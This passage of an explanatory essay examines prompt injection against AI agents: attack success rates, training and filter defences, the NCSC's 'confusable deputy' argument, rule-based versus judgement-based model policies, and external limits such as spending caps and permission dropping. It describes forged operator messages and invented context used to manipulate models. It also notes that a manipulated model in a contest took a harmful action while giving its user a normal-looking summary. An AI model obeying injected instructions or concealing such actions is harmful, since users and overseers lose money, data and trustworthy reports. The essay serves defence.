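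The researchers then collected more varied attacks and trained the model to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. On a standard test, ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their instructions about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

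It is common sense to ask whether an action serves the user, and a good employee would do so without being told. A small model learned to do this through specific training, so better judgement can make a model harder to exploit even if its general ability doesn't improve.

A reminder can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly told five models not to follow injected instructions, using a set of tasks where attacks worked especially well. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The models could evidently recognize many of the attacks but had not been using that ability. However, the reminder also gave them a rule to follow, in addition to prompting them to think. One model, Gemma-3-12B, became noticeably worse at the user's tasks.

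### Filters around the model

One of Anthropic's filters looks for suspicious instructions in what the model is about to read, and another blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. In the browsing test, they reduced the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero without changing the model's own judgement.

None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a hopeful conclusion from this. The true success rate could still be about 0.2%, and the uncertainty is greater if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Real attackers may also find approaches that the testers did not.

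Other filters do less well. Two programs that screen chats left the attack success rate at about 44% in Nguyen and colleagues' difficult set. In the Qwen experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked most attacks by discarding any document it flagged as suspicious. This left the model without information it needed, and under one attack it finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

### The NCSC's argument

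In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never disappear. He compared it with a much older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending their own commands separately from the text that users type.

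Language models have no equivalent separation. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to assess a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. Marking the CV as data makes the trick less likely to work but can't rule it out.

He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. An operator that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

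The argument gives a good reason to expect some attacks to succeed, but it doesn't show how many will. A developer could cut the success rate a hundredfold and still be unable to promise that the next attack will fail.

Common sense helps a clerk catch a crude trick but not a perfect forgery, so better judgement should stop crude attacks first and leave the convincing ones. The contest results fit this pattern. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. However, specific training could produce the same pattern, so the results don't show that Opus 4.5 had better common sense.

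### Fixed rules and cultivated judgement

Developers also have to decide how a model should act when it can't be sure whom to believe. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic distinguishes between clear rules and good judgement applied in context, and mainly favours judgement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need broad principles to handle new situations, and that mechanically following specific rules isn't enough.

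In its constitution, Anthropic attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The models' failure on the car wash question resembles a lack of wisdom, since they had the relevant fact and did not use it.

OpenAI puts more weight on authority. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), a model settles conflicts by following a chain of command. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines. By default, the model ignores instructions in untrusted material. A rule in the first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already required models to treat instructions in files and tool outputs as information. OpenAI also says that its goal as a company is to benefit humanity, but that it does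 not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

The two approaches overlap. The legal scholar Yuval Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic also ranks Claude's priorities and sets hard constraints. OpenAI's rules still need interpretation. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* criticizes many of OpenAI's examples for having obvious answers, so they don't show what the rules allow in difficult cases.

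People can exploit a rule by appearing to satisfy it. If a chatbot must obey its operator, an attacker can forge a message from the operator. If no refund may exceed $50, a customer can ask for ten refunds. A chatbot with good judgement would treat ten small refunds as one large one, but people can exploit judgement too, by inventing reasons. For example, judgement is meant to consider circumstances such as relationships, and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped far more readily with a request about a steroid when it supposedly came from the user's sister.

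Suppose two customers each write that an $80 lamp arrived broken, and only one is telling the truth. A chatbot that can refund at most $50 gives the honest customer too little, but one that accepts both claims and refunds the full price also pays the liar. If the messages are identical, even a model with excellent judgment can't tell the customers apart from the messages alone. A damage report from the delivery company might help, but the operator has to give the chatbot access to it.

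### Limits that work when the model is wrong

David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, which apply the same limit whatever the model has come to believe. The simplest is a spending cap. Imagine a chatbot that handles 10,000 chats a day. People successfully manipulate it in 0.5% of them, and the payment system allows one refund of up to $50 per chat. The most the operator can lose in a day is:

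10,000 × 0.005 × $50 = $2,500

The operator then switches to a model that people manipulate only a tenth as often. Because it trusts this model more, it raises the limit to $500:

10,000 × 0.0005 × $500 = $2,500

The maximum loss is the same, but in practice it could rise because a larger refund would attract more attackers. A better model makes the operator safer only if the operator doesn't give it enough extra power to cancel the gain.

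The operator could also cap total refunds at $1,000 a day, which would limit its losses from refunds however often the model failed. But an attacker could use up the allowance and leave honest customers waiting.

Identity checks limit whose money and information a chatbot can reach. A login system can show the payment software which orders belong to a customer, and the software can refund only the card that paid. Claiming to be the manager then doesn't work, because the payment software doesn't use the conversation to decide who gets the money. These checks don't stop a real customer from lying about a purchase, or a thief from using the customer's password.

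The same idea applies to hidden instructions. David C cites a principle from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something from an outsider, its permissions should drop to the outsider's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could summarize it but could not send the stranger its owner's files. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a related Microsoft system, FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent. Such restrictions make an assistant less useful, since people often want it to act on what an email says.

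Human approval can cover cases too unusual for a fixed limit. This fits Brachman and Levesque's rule against leaving a potentially harmful system unchecked. Approval works only if the person sees more than the model's account. In Gray Swan's contest, a manipulated model could take a harmful action and still give the user a normal-looking summary. An employee who approves refunds should therefore see the order and the payment record. Even then, someone who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

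All these limits depend on somebody anticipating the harm, as did the compulsory price checks in Project Vend's second phase. They also work better for actions than for advice. A payment system can easily block a $500 refund, but no simple check can establish whether an answer about salt substitutes is safe for the person who asked.
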